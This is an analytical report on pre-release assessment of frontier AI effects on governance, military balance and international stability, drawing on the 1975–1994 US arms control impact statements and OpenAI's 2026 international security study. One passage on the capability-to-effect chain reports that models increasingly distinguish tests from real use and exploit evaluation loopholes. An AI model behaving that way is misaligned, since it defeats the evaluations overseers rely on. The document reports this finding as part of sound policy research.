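# Assessing the effects of frontier AI systems on security and stability before release

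## What a security and stability assessment is and what it would have to predict

A security and stability assessment examines how releasing an AI system is likely to affect governance, the military balance and international stability. It is done before the decision to release the system. Governments and frontier developers (the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability) already examine models before release, but they mostly test what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or help a novice make a pathogen. Hardly anyone has a duty to assess how the use of a model would affect governments, armed forces and relations between states.

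No law appears to require the full analysis, though some require parts of it. The nearest precedent is a 1975 US statute on arms control impact statements, which dealt with weapons. The current US review of AI models is voluntary. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a bill introduced in November 2026 would make reviews mandatory but limit them to serious cyber threats and assistance with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

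The large surveys of AI risk have the same gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has chapters on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, loss of control and labour markets, but none on the military balance or relations between states. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) acknowledges that military uses are an important part of the subject but excludes them. This may be partly because of how diplomats have divided the work. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) note in *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* that the negotiators of the UN's Global Digital Compact largely excluded the weaponisation of civilian AI because military matters were beyond their scope, while the main talks on military AI have dealt almost entirely with systems built for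 armed forces. Both sets of talks therefore mostly leave out commercial models that change what armed forces can do.

### Capability evaluations, safety cases and impact assessments

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. An impact assessment is wider than either. The International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA) defines it as the process of identifying the future consequences of a current or proposed action, and defines an impact as the difference between what would happen with the action and without it. The practice grew out of environmental law, and most countries now require it for projects that may damage the environment.

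To test a model that finds flaws in software, an evaluator would give it a set of programs and record how many flaws it finds, how serious they are, whether it can write code that exploits them, and how much this costs. The results describe the model's performance under those test conditions, not the effects its release would have on security and stability.

A developer that wants to sell access to the model could then write a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts. The scope states the conditions of use, such as access for vetted security firms whose activity is monitored. The objectives set the acceptable level of risk, the arguments explain why the system meets it, and the evidence, including the evaluator's results, supports the arguments. The reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe until persuaded otherwise.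 For a weak model, the developer can argue from inability, meaning that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. That argument fails for a model that finds serious flaws, so the developer has to show instead that its safeguards hold.

An impact assessor would have to ask who gets the model first, whether software companies can repair flaws as fast as the model finds them, whether intelligence services keep some of the flaws for their own use, and what a rival state does if it believes its military networks are open to attack. Even if the model passed its safety case and no customer caused a disaster, its release could still leave one government with a large stock of usable flaws and another government alarmed. Buhl and colleagues do count severe disruption of the social and political order as a catastrophic risk, but the objective in their worked sketch is defined in terms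 of deaths. It treats a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of an event that kills at least 1,000 people as unacceptable.

The engineers who developed the safety case would object to extending it to these further questions. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate domains, and that a "national security safety case" would surprise safety engineers. They also find that AI researchers tend to write the case after development, to justify deployment, whereas in aviation or nuclear power it begins with the design and continues until decommissioning. One published framework on cyber risk offers evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, but no argument connecting that evidence to the claim. Such an argument will be even harder to make about the behaviour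 of states, which is a much broader question than cyberattack.

Existing standards for impact assessment do not fill the gap. The International Organization for Standardization's standard for AI system impact assessments, ISO/IEC 42005 (ISO, 2025), covers unintended uses, foreseeable misuse and the environment in which a system operates. It addresses effects on individuals, groups and society, but its table of contents has no heading for states or armed forces.

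### Developers' safety frameworks

Developers work mainly from their own documents, usually called safety frameworks. A framework applies to all of a company's frontier models, whereas a safety case concerns one system. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

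Most frameworks follow the same steps. The developer describes a threat, such as an attacker who automates cyberattacks with the model, and sets a capability threshold, which is what a model would have to be able to do for that threat to become severe. Evaluators test whether a model is approaching the threshold, typically during training, before deployment and afterwards. If it is, the developer commits to protecting the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) against theft and restricting what users can do with it. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. Companies revise these documents often. METR compared version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and its *Published company policies* now lists version 3.1.

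The most common threats in METR's comparison are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Some frameworks add manipulation or loss of control. None of the twelve frameworks lists a shift in the military balance or a loss of stability between states. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework came closest, with a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That threshold covers the capability a state could gain, but not how neighbouring states would respond. California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, also focuses on thresholds for catastrophic risk.

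### What the assessment is about

Governance covers a government's capacity to do its work, its legitimacy among the people it governs, and the concentration of power in a ruling group or a company. Effects on governance are hard to establish even after the event. Boulanin and colleagues describe a fabricated audio clip of the pro-European candidate seeming to discuss electoral fraud, which appeared just before the 2023 Slovak parliamentary election. The clip spread widely and he lost. Analysts still disagree about whether it decided the result, and nobody has firmly established that Russia was directly involved. An assessor would have to forecast effects of this kind before release.

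The military balance is the relative ability of states to use, threaten or resist force. AI could shift it faster than most technologies, because a lead in AI may help a state build better AI and advance in other fields. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on safeguards built into AI hardware, cites this feedback loop as a reason for particular concern.

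International stability has two parts. Crisis stability means that no side gains by striking first in a crisis, and arms-race stability means that no side feels pressed to build up because of what a rival is building. Both differ from an even balance of power. The hardware paper distinguishes a guarantee that AI development will roughly preserve the balance of power among major states from a guarantee that, even if the balance shifts, AI development will not threaten other states' sovereignty, above all by undermining their nuclear deterrents. A state could therefore grow stronger without giving anyone a reason to strike first, while two evenly matched states are in a dangerous position if both fear a disarming attack.

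Researchers disagree about how AI affects stability. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, describes two opposed views. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the prospect of a rival's superintelligent AI could create an opportunity for a disarming preventive strike. Edward Geist argues that AI may help armed forces deceive each other, which would make such a strike less reliable and help preserve nuclear deterrence. Lonergan concludes that AI will have no uniform effect on deterrence because "military AI" and "deterrence" each cover too many different things. If she is right, a single stability score for a model would be nearly worthless, and an assessment would have to specify the states, the weapons and the kind of crisis.

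### From a capability to an effect

Five links connect a model to any of these outcomes: the capability, access to it, its adoption by organisations that matter, the effect of that adoption, and the response of rivals.

Evaluators can measure capability directly, but these measurements have become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability may go undetected before deployment. A model can also improve after the test, when users connect it to better tools. Buhl and colleagues allow for this in their sketch by including a safety margin for a year of expected improvement. The developer must prepare a new case when that year ends.

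Access depends on what the developer chooses to release and on whether the model is stolen. Adoption is slower and less predictable than access. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) describes armed forces as at risk both of adopting a useful technology too late and of relying too early on one that does not yet work. Lonergan cites Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, who expect AI to be most useful to armed forces in organisation, planning and logistics, and do not expect it to replace human judgement in combat. If they are right, a very capable model might change the battlefield little for some years.

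Even after an armed force adopts a system, it may be unclear whether the system will improve or worsen security and stability. Faster cyber operations help attackers find flaws and help defenders repair them. Speed can make a threat of punishment more credible, as Lonergan observes, but it can also weaken the reassurance that a threat needs to work, because the adversary may doubt that anyone could stop the punishment in time. CNAS sees a similar ambiguity in intelligence. As military power moves into software, governments may find it harder to judge each other's strength, or AI analysis may make that strength easier to see and so reduce miscalculation.

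How rivals will respond is probably the hardest link to predict, since it depends on what they believe. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for independent audits of AI companies, warns that a lack of verified information about competitors' capabilities can feed an arms race. A 2021 CNAS paper describes armed forces that cut testing short because they fear that others will deploy first. It considers talk of an AI arms race overblown and is more concerned about a race to the bottom on safety. Rivals might also respond before any product reaches the market. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) raises the possibility that a rapid lead in AI could move rival states to take military action before the leader has consolidated it.

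Uncertainty compounds along the chain. Suppose an assessor has an 80 per cent chance of being right about each link, given that they were right about the earlier ones. The chance of being right about all five is then 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The 80 per cent figure is invented and seems too high for the last link. An honest assessment would therefore present several scenarios, stating the assumption made at each link, rather than a single prediction.

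The whole chain can occur without anyone doing wrong. Boulanin and colleagues distinguish misuse from accidents and structural risks. Misuse is the use of a technology in ways its makers did not intend and would find harmful. Structural risks arise when development and deployment have unintended effects on society at large. A defence ministry that buys a model and uses it exactly as the seller intended may still alarm its neighbours. Existing frameworks deal mainly with misuse and malfunction, so assessing this kind of effect would be the main new work.

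### The baseline

The baseline is what would happen without the release, including what rivals' models and open models would soon make possible anyway. This follows from IAIA's definition of an impact as the difference between what would happen with an action and without it. If a competitor is going to offer the same ability to find software flaws in six months, the release brings that ability forward by six months and changes who has it first. Having it six months earlier may matter a great deal to the owners of unpatched software, but the effect is much smaller than that of the whole capability.

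Some safety frameworks already use a fixed baseline. For its "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, OpenAI measures the help a model gives against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons uses a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline keeps the standard from slipping as each release makes the next one look ordinary, but it overstates what any single release changes.

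A baseline that moves with the market can instead understate the effects of releases. If every developer says that others are about to release something similar, each assessment can find an effect near zero even when the releases together have a very large effect. Environmental assessors met the same problem with many small projects on one river or coast, and IAIA lists cumulative assessment among the forms of the practice. A security and stability assessment would need to estimate both the effect of the release compared with what is about to exist anyway and the combined effect of recent releases compared with the situation at a fixed date.

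### The stages at which a model becomes available

"Release" covers several decisions. After training a model, the developer may use it itself, which is called internal deployment, whether or not it later releases the model to others. A staged release gives selected users access first and others later. A general release opens the model to the public, usually on the developer's own servers. Publishing the weights lets anyone download the model and run it elsewhere.

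| Stage | What the developer can take back | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Training | It can stop the run and delete the weights | Knowledge of the methods; any stolen copy |
| Internal deployment | It can switch the model off | Research already done; anything the model did to outside systems |
| Staged release | It can withdraw access user by user | What users learned or built, such as a list of software flaws |
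| General release on its own servers | It can restrict, roll back or withdraw the model | The same, among far more users |
| Publication of weights | Almost nothing | Every copy, including altered copies without safeguards |

Publishing a model's weights is the one step that ends the developer's control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the risks as spreading internationally and irreversibly once the weights are released, and the safeguards as relatively easy to remove. Where harm may be widespread and hard to undo, the World Internet Conference recommends testing before deployment and preserving the options of human takeover, reduced functions, rollback and shutdown. A developer cannot use any of these four options on a copy that someone else is running.

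At the earlier stages, the developer can withdraw access but cannot undo the effects that access has already had. A government that has used a model for a month to find flaws in another state's networks still has the list of flaws after its account closes. A rival that has begun a weapons programme in response may continue it even after the developer withdraws the product.

The most reversible form of release is not always the safest for crisis stability, and irrevocable access can even be deliberate. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes an arrangement in which a leading developer's model would run on controlled hardware in another state. That state could use the model permanently and in private but could not inspect it. The purpose is to reassure the state that it would not have to trust the developer to keep the service running.

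Outsiders see less of internal deployment than of any other stage. According to the Singapore document, developers now use AI systems to automate major parts of their own safety and oversight work. The document calls for research into how to alert outside authorities when an internal deployment crosses a regulatory threshold. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, already requires safeguards during development for models at its "Critical" level, regardless of deployment plans. An assessment tied only to public release would miss cases where a developer, or a government working with one, gained a large advantage from an unreleased model.

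## Arms control impact statements in the United States, 1975 to 1994

Between 1975 and 1994, US law required the executive branch to tell Congress, before it funded a major weapons programme, how the programme would affect arms control. The idea for these arms control impact statements came from the environmental impact statements that federal agencies were already writing on their larger projects under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1969.

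Congress also wanted to strengthen the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), a small body that advised the president. Staats (1977), in *Statements That Analyze Effects Of Proposed Programs On Arms Control Need Improvement*, traces the law to a 1974 review by a House subcommittee. Elmer Staats, who headed the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor of the executive branch, reports that members thought ACDA had lost influence and doubted whether the executive branch fully considered arms control when it chose weapons.

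A statement was supposed to weigh a programme's good and bad effects. The points in a programme's favour were that it made forces less vulnerable, strengthened deterrence, was easy to verify and did not encourage an arms race. These criteria are close to what are now called crisis stability and arms-race stability.

### The bill and the objections to it

Representative Clement Zablocki and five colleagues introduced the bill, H.R. 1550, in January 1975. It would have required a department to send ACDA a detailed statement at least 30 days before asking Congress to authorise a large weapons programme. The statement would have covered the programme's mission, its effect on arms control and the alternatives to it. ACDA's director would then have had 30 days to write his own report, and Congress would have received both documents.

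The Defense Department's general counsel set out the department's objections in a letter to the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee (Hoffmann, 1975). He feared that private parties would use the statements to challenge sensitive defence policies in court, as they were doing under environmental law. His fear was reasonable. In 1971 opponents of Cannikin, an underground nuclear test, had sued over the adequacy of its environmental statement and sought classified analyses that cast doubt on the government's account of the risks. They lost in the Supreme Court and the test went ahead, but the litigation produced seven court decisions.

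Hoffmann also thought the statements would be costly and slow, especially if the department had to write a new one at each stage from research to deployment. In his view, ACDA's director already had enough influence through the National Security Council (NSC) meetings he was invited to.

The administration was divided over the bill. According to an NSC staff memo filed with Hoffmann's letter, the State Department and ACDA expected Congress to pass some version of it. They wanted a compromise in which Congress would receive one statement agreed within the administration and no separate report from ACDA. Henry Kissinger sided with the Defense Department and opposed any statement. In its position paper, the administration warned of lawsuits and workload. It also warned that a formal duty would make ACDA an adversary of the departments, restrict the informal flow of information to it, and draw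 Congress's attention to the form of the statements and away from arms control.

### What the law required

The statute took effect on 29 November 1975 as section 36 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act. It covered three groups of programmes.

| Programme | Cost threshold | When Congress had to receive a statement |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, and facilities or vehicles intended primarily to deliver them | None | With every funding request |
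| Other weapons, ammunition and military facilities | Over $250 million in total, or over $50 million a year | With every funding request |
| Other "weapons systems or technology" | None | Only if the NSC, on the advice of ACDA's director, found a significant impact on arms control |

An agency preparing a budget or legislative proposal for one of these programmes had to give ACDA's director full and timely access to detailed information. The director could then analyse the programme and advise the NSC, the budget office and the agency. The request to Congress had to include "a complete statement" analysing the programme's impact on arms control policy and negotiations. Certain committees could then ask the director for advice, which he could give after informing the Secretary of State.

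The enacted text was weaker than the bill. It dropped ACDA's separate report to Congress, the 30-day periods and the requirement to discuss alternatives, and it did not specify who should draft the statement. It also barred every court, "under any law", from compelling an agency to comply or reviewing whether it had complied adequately. Hoffmann's position on lawsuits had therefore prevailed, and only Congress could enforce the duty.

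The 1975 law had no rules on classifying the statements. Congress added some in 1978, but the executive branch was already producing unclassified versions with the secret passages removed.

### The statement on the air-launched cruise missile

Staats reprints one of these unclassified versions, which Congress received in January 1977. It is about a page long and concerns the air-launched cruise missile, a subsonic, nuclear-armed missile released from a bomber.

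The statement describes the missile, planned for operational use in 1980, and its development schedule. It concludes that the programme is consistent with all American obligations, because the interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic arms does not cover bombers or their weapons. It adds that the two sides are negotiating limits on cruise missiles but have not agreed on any.

On stability, they argue that the missile would help ageing B-52 bombers get past improving Soviet air defences and so keep the deterrent credible. They say it would add little to either side's ability to strike first, because bombers take so long to reach their targets. The drawback they admit most plainly is that the missile's range is hard to verify. A change in its flight path or its ratio of fuel to payload can extend the range without the other side being able to detect it.

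This is a serious argument about crisis stability, but the drafters' discussion of the arms race is much weaker. They claim that American technology can offset Soviet numbers, without considering whether the Soviet Union would respond by building more long-range cruise missiles or air defences. They also do not compare the missile with other ways of keeping the bomber force effective.

### The 1977 audit

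Most of the other statements were worse. Staats judged the first two sets against three purposes he drew from the legislative history: to make the executive branch consider arms control formally and systematically, to give Congress more and better information, and to give ACDA a larger role. He concluded that the statements had not achieved these purposes.

The first set of statements reached Congress in August 1976, after Congress had authorised the defence budget and just before its final vote on appropriations. An ACDA official estimated that about 70 programmes might legally need statements, but the administration submitted 16. Most were no longer than a paragraph and dealt overwhelmingly with the programme's benefits.

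In January 1977 the administration submitted 26 statements and a list of 76 other programmes that met the legal criteria but, in its view, had no "prima facie" impact on arms control. The list described each programme briefly but gave no reasons. It included ammunition, a fleet tug and transport helicopters, but also howitzers that could fire nuclear rounds, research on re-entry systems for ballistic missiles, and a strategic missile that bombers already carried for attacks on military and urban-industrial targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of arms control impact statements* (1977), a 414-page study for two committees, challenged the list. According to Staats, the Service's researchers thought roughly half of the 76 programmes needed statements.

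Part of the trouble was selecting programmes by cost. Applied strictly, the thresholds would have required an arms control analysis of routine ammunition purchases, while a cheap chemical or biological weapon could fall below them. The third group in the statute was meant to cover programmes the thresholds missed, but in the first two years no programme chosen under it led to a statement. Staats asked ACDA for a list of the programmes it had considered, and ACDA refused.

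The agencies also disagreed about what the law meant. ACDA wanted long statements that considered which future negotiations a weapon might make possible or rule out, while the Defense Department wanted short ones limited to negotiations already under way. The Defense Department generally got its way. The agencies agreed on only three broad criteria: a programme's effect on international negotiations, its consistency with the administration's policy, and its compliance with existing agreements. ACDA never formally adopted its own more searching list of questions, which covered crisis stability, verification and the likely level of violence.

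Changing who drafted the statements made little difference. In the first year, the Defense Department and the agency that developed nuclear warheads drafted statements on their own programmes, and ACDA commented. In the second year, an NSC staff member drafted the statements on defence programmes from ACDA's internal analyses. Staats compared ten of those analyses with the final statements. The internal versions were longer, but they would have given Congress little additional analysis, and only a few mentioned further disadvantages. He acknowledged that ACDA might have written differently for Congress than for its own director. Still, the comparison suggests that an independent drafter alone would not have fixed the statements.

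Staats thought the statements were thin in large part because defense officials feared that critics would use anything they disclosed against their programmes. One official complained that Congress had asked them to shoot themselves in the foot. Some also became more guarded with ACDA. An ACDA official said they had once answered questions by telephone but now insisted on meetings, and sometimes let analysts read documents but not take notes. ACDA could have appealed, but it was reluctant to risk losing information it needed for negotiations. The administration had predicted this effect in 1975, although the Defense Department, which was restricting access, had also opposed the law.

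The statements were short but took a lot of work. ACDA's director testified that his staff had spent 6,400 hours on the second set, or about 250 hours for each of the 26 statements. They spent much of that time defending ACDA's reading of the law to other agencies.

Staats still thought the idea had merit and did not recommend amending the law. He wanted clearer criteria and a larger role for ACDA. He also cautioned that even good statements would not prove that officials had taken arms control into account in their decisions. The administration promised to improve the process and gave ACDA most of the responsibility for the next set. ACDA's *Interagency Review of the Fiscal Year 1979 Arms Control Impact Statements* (1977), a memo to the other agencies, set out a plan to complete 32 papers covering some 72 programmes by early December. The sponsoring departments would still supply the descriptions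 and funding figures.

### The 1978 audit

The next audit, GAO's *Improved Procedures Needed for Identifying Programs Requiring Arms Control Impact Statements* (1978), counted 300 lines in the defence and energy budgets that met the legal criteria for requiring a statement. The statements submitted in March 1978 covered only about half of them. A budget line is a smaller unit than a programme, so the figure of 300 is not comparable with the earlier estimate of 70 programmes.

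ACDA officials told the auditors that they had judged some items to have no significant effect on arms control and had overlooked others. They also said that the Department of Energy had not given them its complete budget presentations and that they had worked from the previous year's budget documents. Only the first reason involves a judgement about arms control. The others are record-keeping failures that better procedures could have fixed.

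The auditors also found 24 items of conceptual research that met the criteria. The agencies were already arguing over whether to analyse such early work. ACDA wanted to analyse programmes while arms control concerns could still influence their design, but defence and energy officials did not want to analyse research with no application yet. In 1977, Staats had accepted that analysing some conceptual research might be unproductive, but he opposed excluding early development altogether because harmful features are often harder to change once a design is settled.

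### Civilian technology with military uses

Whether the law covered civilian technology matters more for AI than the cost thresholds do. The statute's third group covered "weapons systems or technology", and the agencies disagreed about whether "weapons" applied to both nouns. If it applied only to "systems", ACDA could ask for statements on civilian technology, such as the use of lasers to separate isotopes. ACDA wanted to include the breeder reactor, a civilian reactor that produces nuclear fuel, some of which can also be used in weapons.

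The Department of Energy asked the Justice Department for an opinion. In the reply, *Arms Control and Disarmament Act (22 U.S.C. § 2576)* (1978), issued that February, Larry Hammond concluded that the law covered only weapons technology, because the rest of the section dealt with weapons and the House committee had described its purpose in terms of defence programmes. He also cited an amendment on transfers of nuclear material to foreign countries, which the chair had ruled out of order because the section concerned only defence systems.

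Congress changed the wording less than six months later. According to the notes to *Arms control information* in the U.S. Code, an amendment of 8 August 1978 replaced the disputed phrase with "technology with potential military application or weapons systems". The amendment also allowed the executive branch to submit a single request for a group of related programmes. This partly answered a criticism in the 1977 audit that the thresholds led agencies to analyse each weapon in isolation, even though a weapon's effect might depend on what else the armed forces deployed.

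The new wording settled the legal argument. But a great deal of civilian technology has some potential military application, and the NSC still had to decide which cases were significant. In the fiscal 1978 round, before the amendment, it had declined to call for statements on nuclear energy research, partly because its staff thought the process should not cover civilian or dual-purpose technology.

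A general-purpose AI model would raise the same difficulty. Hammond's reading would exclude a model built for commercial customers, even if armed forces later came to depend on it. The amended wording would include almost any capable model, so deciding which ones required a full analysis would take a separate test. Cost would be a poor test, since a small model specialised in finding software flaws might matter more to an armed force than an expensive general one.

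### Repeal and the comparison with environmental law

On 30 April 1994, Congress abolished the duty to write statements and removed the ban on court review. Agencies must still share information, now with the Secretary of State. An agency seeking funds for technology with potential military application may therefore have to supply information about it, but nobody has to write a statement for Congress based on that information.

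In *Un-Repeal* (2022), Koplow calls the statements a "conspicuous failure". He says the process consumed immense bureaucratic resources and hardly ever changed a decision, while environmental impact statements quickly became routine and spread to other levels of government and other countries. His judgement covers the whole life of the law, whereas the two audits cover only its first three rounds.

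David Koplow, a legal scholar, compares the two kinds of statement to find out which features explain their different outcomes. He proposes reviving arms control statements, modified using lessons from other fields. The new version would require broader and more systematic analysis of weapons decisions and inform Congress and the public early enough for them to take part in the debate.

Access to the courts seems to be the most important difference between the two systems. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Much more than you ever wanted to know about NEPA* explains that NEPA gives nobody a right to sue. Plaintiffs instead sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, a general law on the conduct of agencies, and argue that a statement has left out an effect or is otherwise inadequate. Section 36 ruled out such suits, so an agency that wrote one paragraph on a nuclear missile risked irritating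 a congressional committee, but no court could order it to redo the statement.

Environmental law also treats a finding of no impact more seriously. Agencies can exempt routine kinds of action without assessing each one. For other actions whose effects might not be significant, an agency could do a shorter assessment first. Under the rules that Marten Law's *Debt ceiling agreement aims to speed simplify NEPA review* describes, it could then skip the full statement if it formally found that the effects would not be significant. Plaintiffs often litigated the factors behind such findings. The list of 76 programmes had no comparable assessment behind it, and nobody could challenge it in court.

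The drafters' self-interest is a weaker explanation. Agencies that write environmental statements on projects they want to build also have a reason to play down the harm, but people outside the agency can object when they do.

Secrecy probably mattered as well, though it did not make public analysis of weapons programmes impossible. The Federation of American Scientists' *Environmental Assessment Reveals New Details About the Air Force’s ICBM Replacement Plan* draws on an environmental review for new information about a nuclear missile programme. A weapons programme can still require a public review of its effects on matters like water supplies, transport and air quality, but not of its effect on an arms race. However, the Supreme Court held in 1981 that agencies need not disclose properly classified information in environmental statements, and that courts cannot order a statement on a project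 whose existence is secret.

Court review might have made arms control impact statements more complete without making them better at predicting broad effects. *The National Environmental Policy Act and Agency Policy Making*, which reflects the experience of the 1970s, argues that pressure to widen an agency's outlook has to come from the public through the courts. But it also says that the statements and lawsuits of that period dealt with particular roads and coal mines and left the highway programme and coal-leasing policy largely unexamined. Effects on the military balance are more like those broad policy questions than like the effects of a single road. The environmental and arms control laws also differed in so many ways that comparing their histories cannot show how much any one difference mattered.

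### How far the comparison applies to a private product

The arms control law tied impact statements to requests for public money, which gave Congress a natural time to demand them. The National Environmental Policy Act applies to federal actions, and covers private projects mainly when they need a federal permit, funding or land. A company releasing an AI model with its own money may need none of these, so a duty to assess the model's effects before release would need another trigger, such as the mandatory reviews in current American bills.

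An AI developer would also be reluctant to disclose information, possibly more so than Defense officials were. Those officials worried about critics in Congress, but a developer would also have to worry about competitors, customers and people who might sue it. It would know less than ACDA did about how rival states were likely to respond, because ACDA took part in arms control negotiations and could draw on government intelligence.

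The case for excluding court review is weaker for a commercial product than for a secret weapon. Some evidence, such as a list of unrepaired software flaws, would still need protection, but a judge could check whether a developer had considered an obvious effect without publishing that list. Delay would be a more serious objection. The cruise missile statement reached Congress about three years before planned operational use, which left time for argument and a lawsuit. If a developer expects a competitor to release a similar model within months, even a short court case could take up most of the time in which its own release would make a difference.

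## OpenAI's 2026 study of AI and international security

In February 2026 OpenAI published *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI could change relations between states. It lists the technical questions that officials would need answered before they could judge those changes, so it is useful here as a developer's own list of what an assessor would have to know. It does not assess any particular model or release, and it avoids predicting how capable AI will become or when it will reach a given level.

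The study draws on published research and interviews with senior figures in national security and some experts on economics. It names 18 interviewees, including a former secretary of the navy, a former national security adviser and the director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. All 18 hold or held posts at American institutions, and one is OpenAI's chief economist. The study quotes several of them but includes no list of questions or tally of answers. It names no Chinese or Russian interviewees, which is a gap because so much in this subject depends on what rivals believe.

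The interviewees often treated adoption as the deciding factor. Richard Danzig, the former navy secretary, compared an armed force that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast with his jaw wired shut. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, described decision-makers who hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. None of the interviewees was confident they could predict what would happen.

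The study covers general models that can plan, reason and coordinate. It leaves out narrow military systems, such as those that guide a weapon in the last phase of an attack, and the effects of AI on human perception and trust. Some interviewees worried about surveillance and the concentration of power, but its list of questions barely covers these subjects, so an assessor would need other sources for most effects on governance.

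### Three pathways

Pruet and colleagues group their questions under three pathways by which AI could affect relations between states.

| Pathway | What an assessor would have to know |
|---|---|
| Deterrence and the use of force | When and how AI will speed up militarily important science; how far it will reduce the resources needed for cyber, chemical, biological and other threats; what would enable it to surpass people at strategy and negotiation |
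| Resources of national power | Whether computing power will become a decisive resource; how far a country's capacity to run models will shape its growth and military advantage; how much computing and research it takes to reach key capabilities; how the costs of training and running models will change |
| Understanding of rivals | Whether AI can infer secrets from unprotected information; how well it can turn many sources into usable options under deception and time pressure; how far it will shorten decisions in complex operations; whether major discoveries can happen in a data centre with little visible from outside; how well it can forecast and shape behaviour |

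A developer could try to answer some of these questions for a single model. Capability evaluations already test whether a model reduces the skill or money an attacker needs. But no test of one model can establish whether computing power will become a decisive national resource, because that depends on many models and on what governments and companies do with them.

### Faster science and the submarine example

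Submarines that carry nuclear missiles help deter an attack because they are hard to find. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. At that rate, by 2040 the science would have reached the level otherwise expected in 2130.

The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. OpenAI's 2026 study estimates that, before the last one enters service, science will be fifty years beyond the level expected by that submarine's planned retirement. The study does not give the dates behind this figure, but it is consistent with the last submarine deploying in about 2040 and retiring in about 2080.

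The result depends heavily on AI speeding up progress tenfold. At that rate, sensing would reach by 2035 the level otherwise expected in 2080. If AI only doubled the rate of progress, this would happen in 2055, giving navies twenty more years to respond. The calculation also covers only the state of the science. Someone would still have to test the new sensors at sea, manufacture them and deploy them across an ocean, while the submarines' owners worked on countermeasures, probably also using AI.

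The example has some basis in current research. Researchers are using AI to distinguish the magnetic traces of submarines from background noise. They are also using it to search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors more practical. Pruet and colleagues report no confirmed breakthrough in that search.

Experts disagree about how much AI will speed up science in general. The study quotes Microsoft's chief executive, whose goal is to compress 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. This is again a factor of ten, but it is a company's ambition, not a measurement. The study also quotes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that AI could slow science if it makes better predictions from wrong theories and so keeps researchers attached to them. In early 2026 Pruet and colleagues found very few measurements of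 AI's effect on science and called for large, careful studies. An assessor would need an even narrower measurement of how much one new model speeds up one field beyond what existing models already do.

### Computing power as a national resource

Pruet and colleagues also ask how differences in computing power between countries translate into differences in national power. The simplest version of the question is whether a country with ten times its adversary's AI computing would make scientific discoveries decisively faster. A government could also invest too much in the wrong kind of AI and fall behind one that spent its money better.

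The cost of reaching an important capability determines who can have it. If it takes far more computing power than anyone has yet bought, only the United States and perhaps China could afford it, and other countries might become militarily irrelevant unless they secured an international agreement. If the cost is very low, small groups could develop destabilising capabilities.

More computing power may also bring sudden jumps in advantage. Suppose an attractive move in a military plan is a trap that can only be seen by looking five decisions ahead. A planner whose AI improves from looking three decisions ahead to four will still miss it, but one whose AI improves from four to five can avoid the trap and set it for a less capable opponent.

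OpenAI's 2026 study suggests two measures for tracking computing power. National Inference Compute is the sustained rate at which a country can produce useful output from AI models at a given quality. Inference means running a trained model, and the output could be counted in tokens, the small pieces of text that models produce. Compute Mobilization Latency is the time between a government's decision to use computing for a national purpose and that capacity coming online.

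An invented example shows why capacity and mobilisation time both matter. Country A can produce 10 units of output a day for its government but needs 60 days to mobilise. Country B can produce only 3 units a day but needs 5 days. In a crisis lasting 30 days, A's government gets nothing and B's gets 75 units. A's total output overtakes B's only after about 84 days, so A's larger capacity would count for more in a long competition than in a short crisis.

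Neither measure is ready to use. Pruet and colleagues give no values for any country, and they do not explain how to compare the quality of different models' output or whether a data centre abroad counts towards the total of its owner's country or its host country. Both measures describe countries, but releasing a model could change them. A model that gives the same quality of output with half the computation would double the National Inference Compute of a country able to run it on its own chips. Publishing the weights would give that gain to many more countries than selling access from the developer's servers.

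### Secrets and warning time

Pruet and colleagues' third pathway concerns whether AI will shorten how long governments can keep secrets. An analyst with a good enough model might work out roughly what ministers said about a war plan without any leak. Technical secrets are also vulnerable because others can discover the same facts independently. British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography, a method of encryption, and kept it secret for years before other researchers described it openly.

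AI could also make new secrets harder to detect. If researchers can make a major discovery inside a small data centre, a rival may see almost nothing from outside. This could strengthen or weaken stability. Leaders who know little about a rival may attack out of fear, but better information may persuade them that they could win a war.

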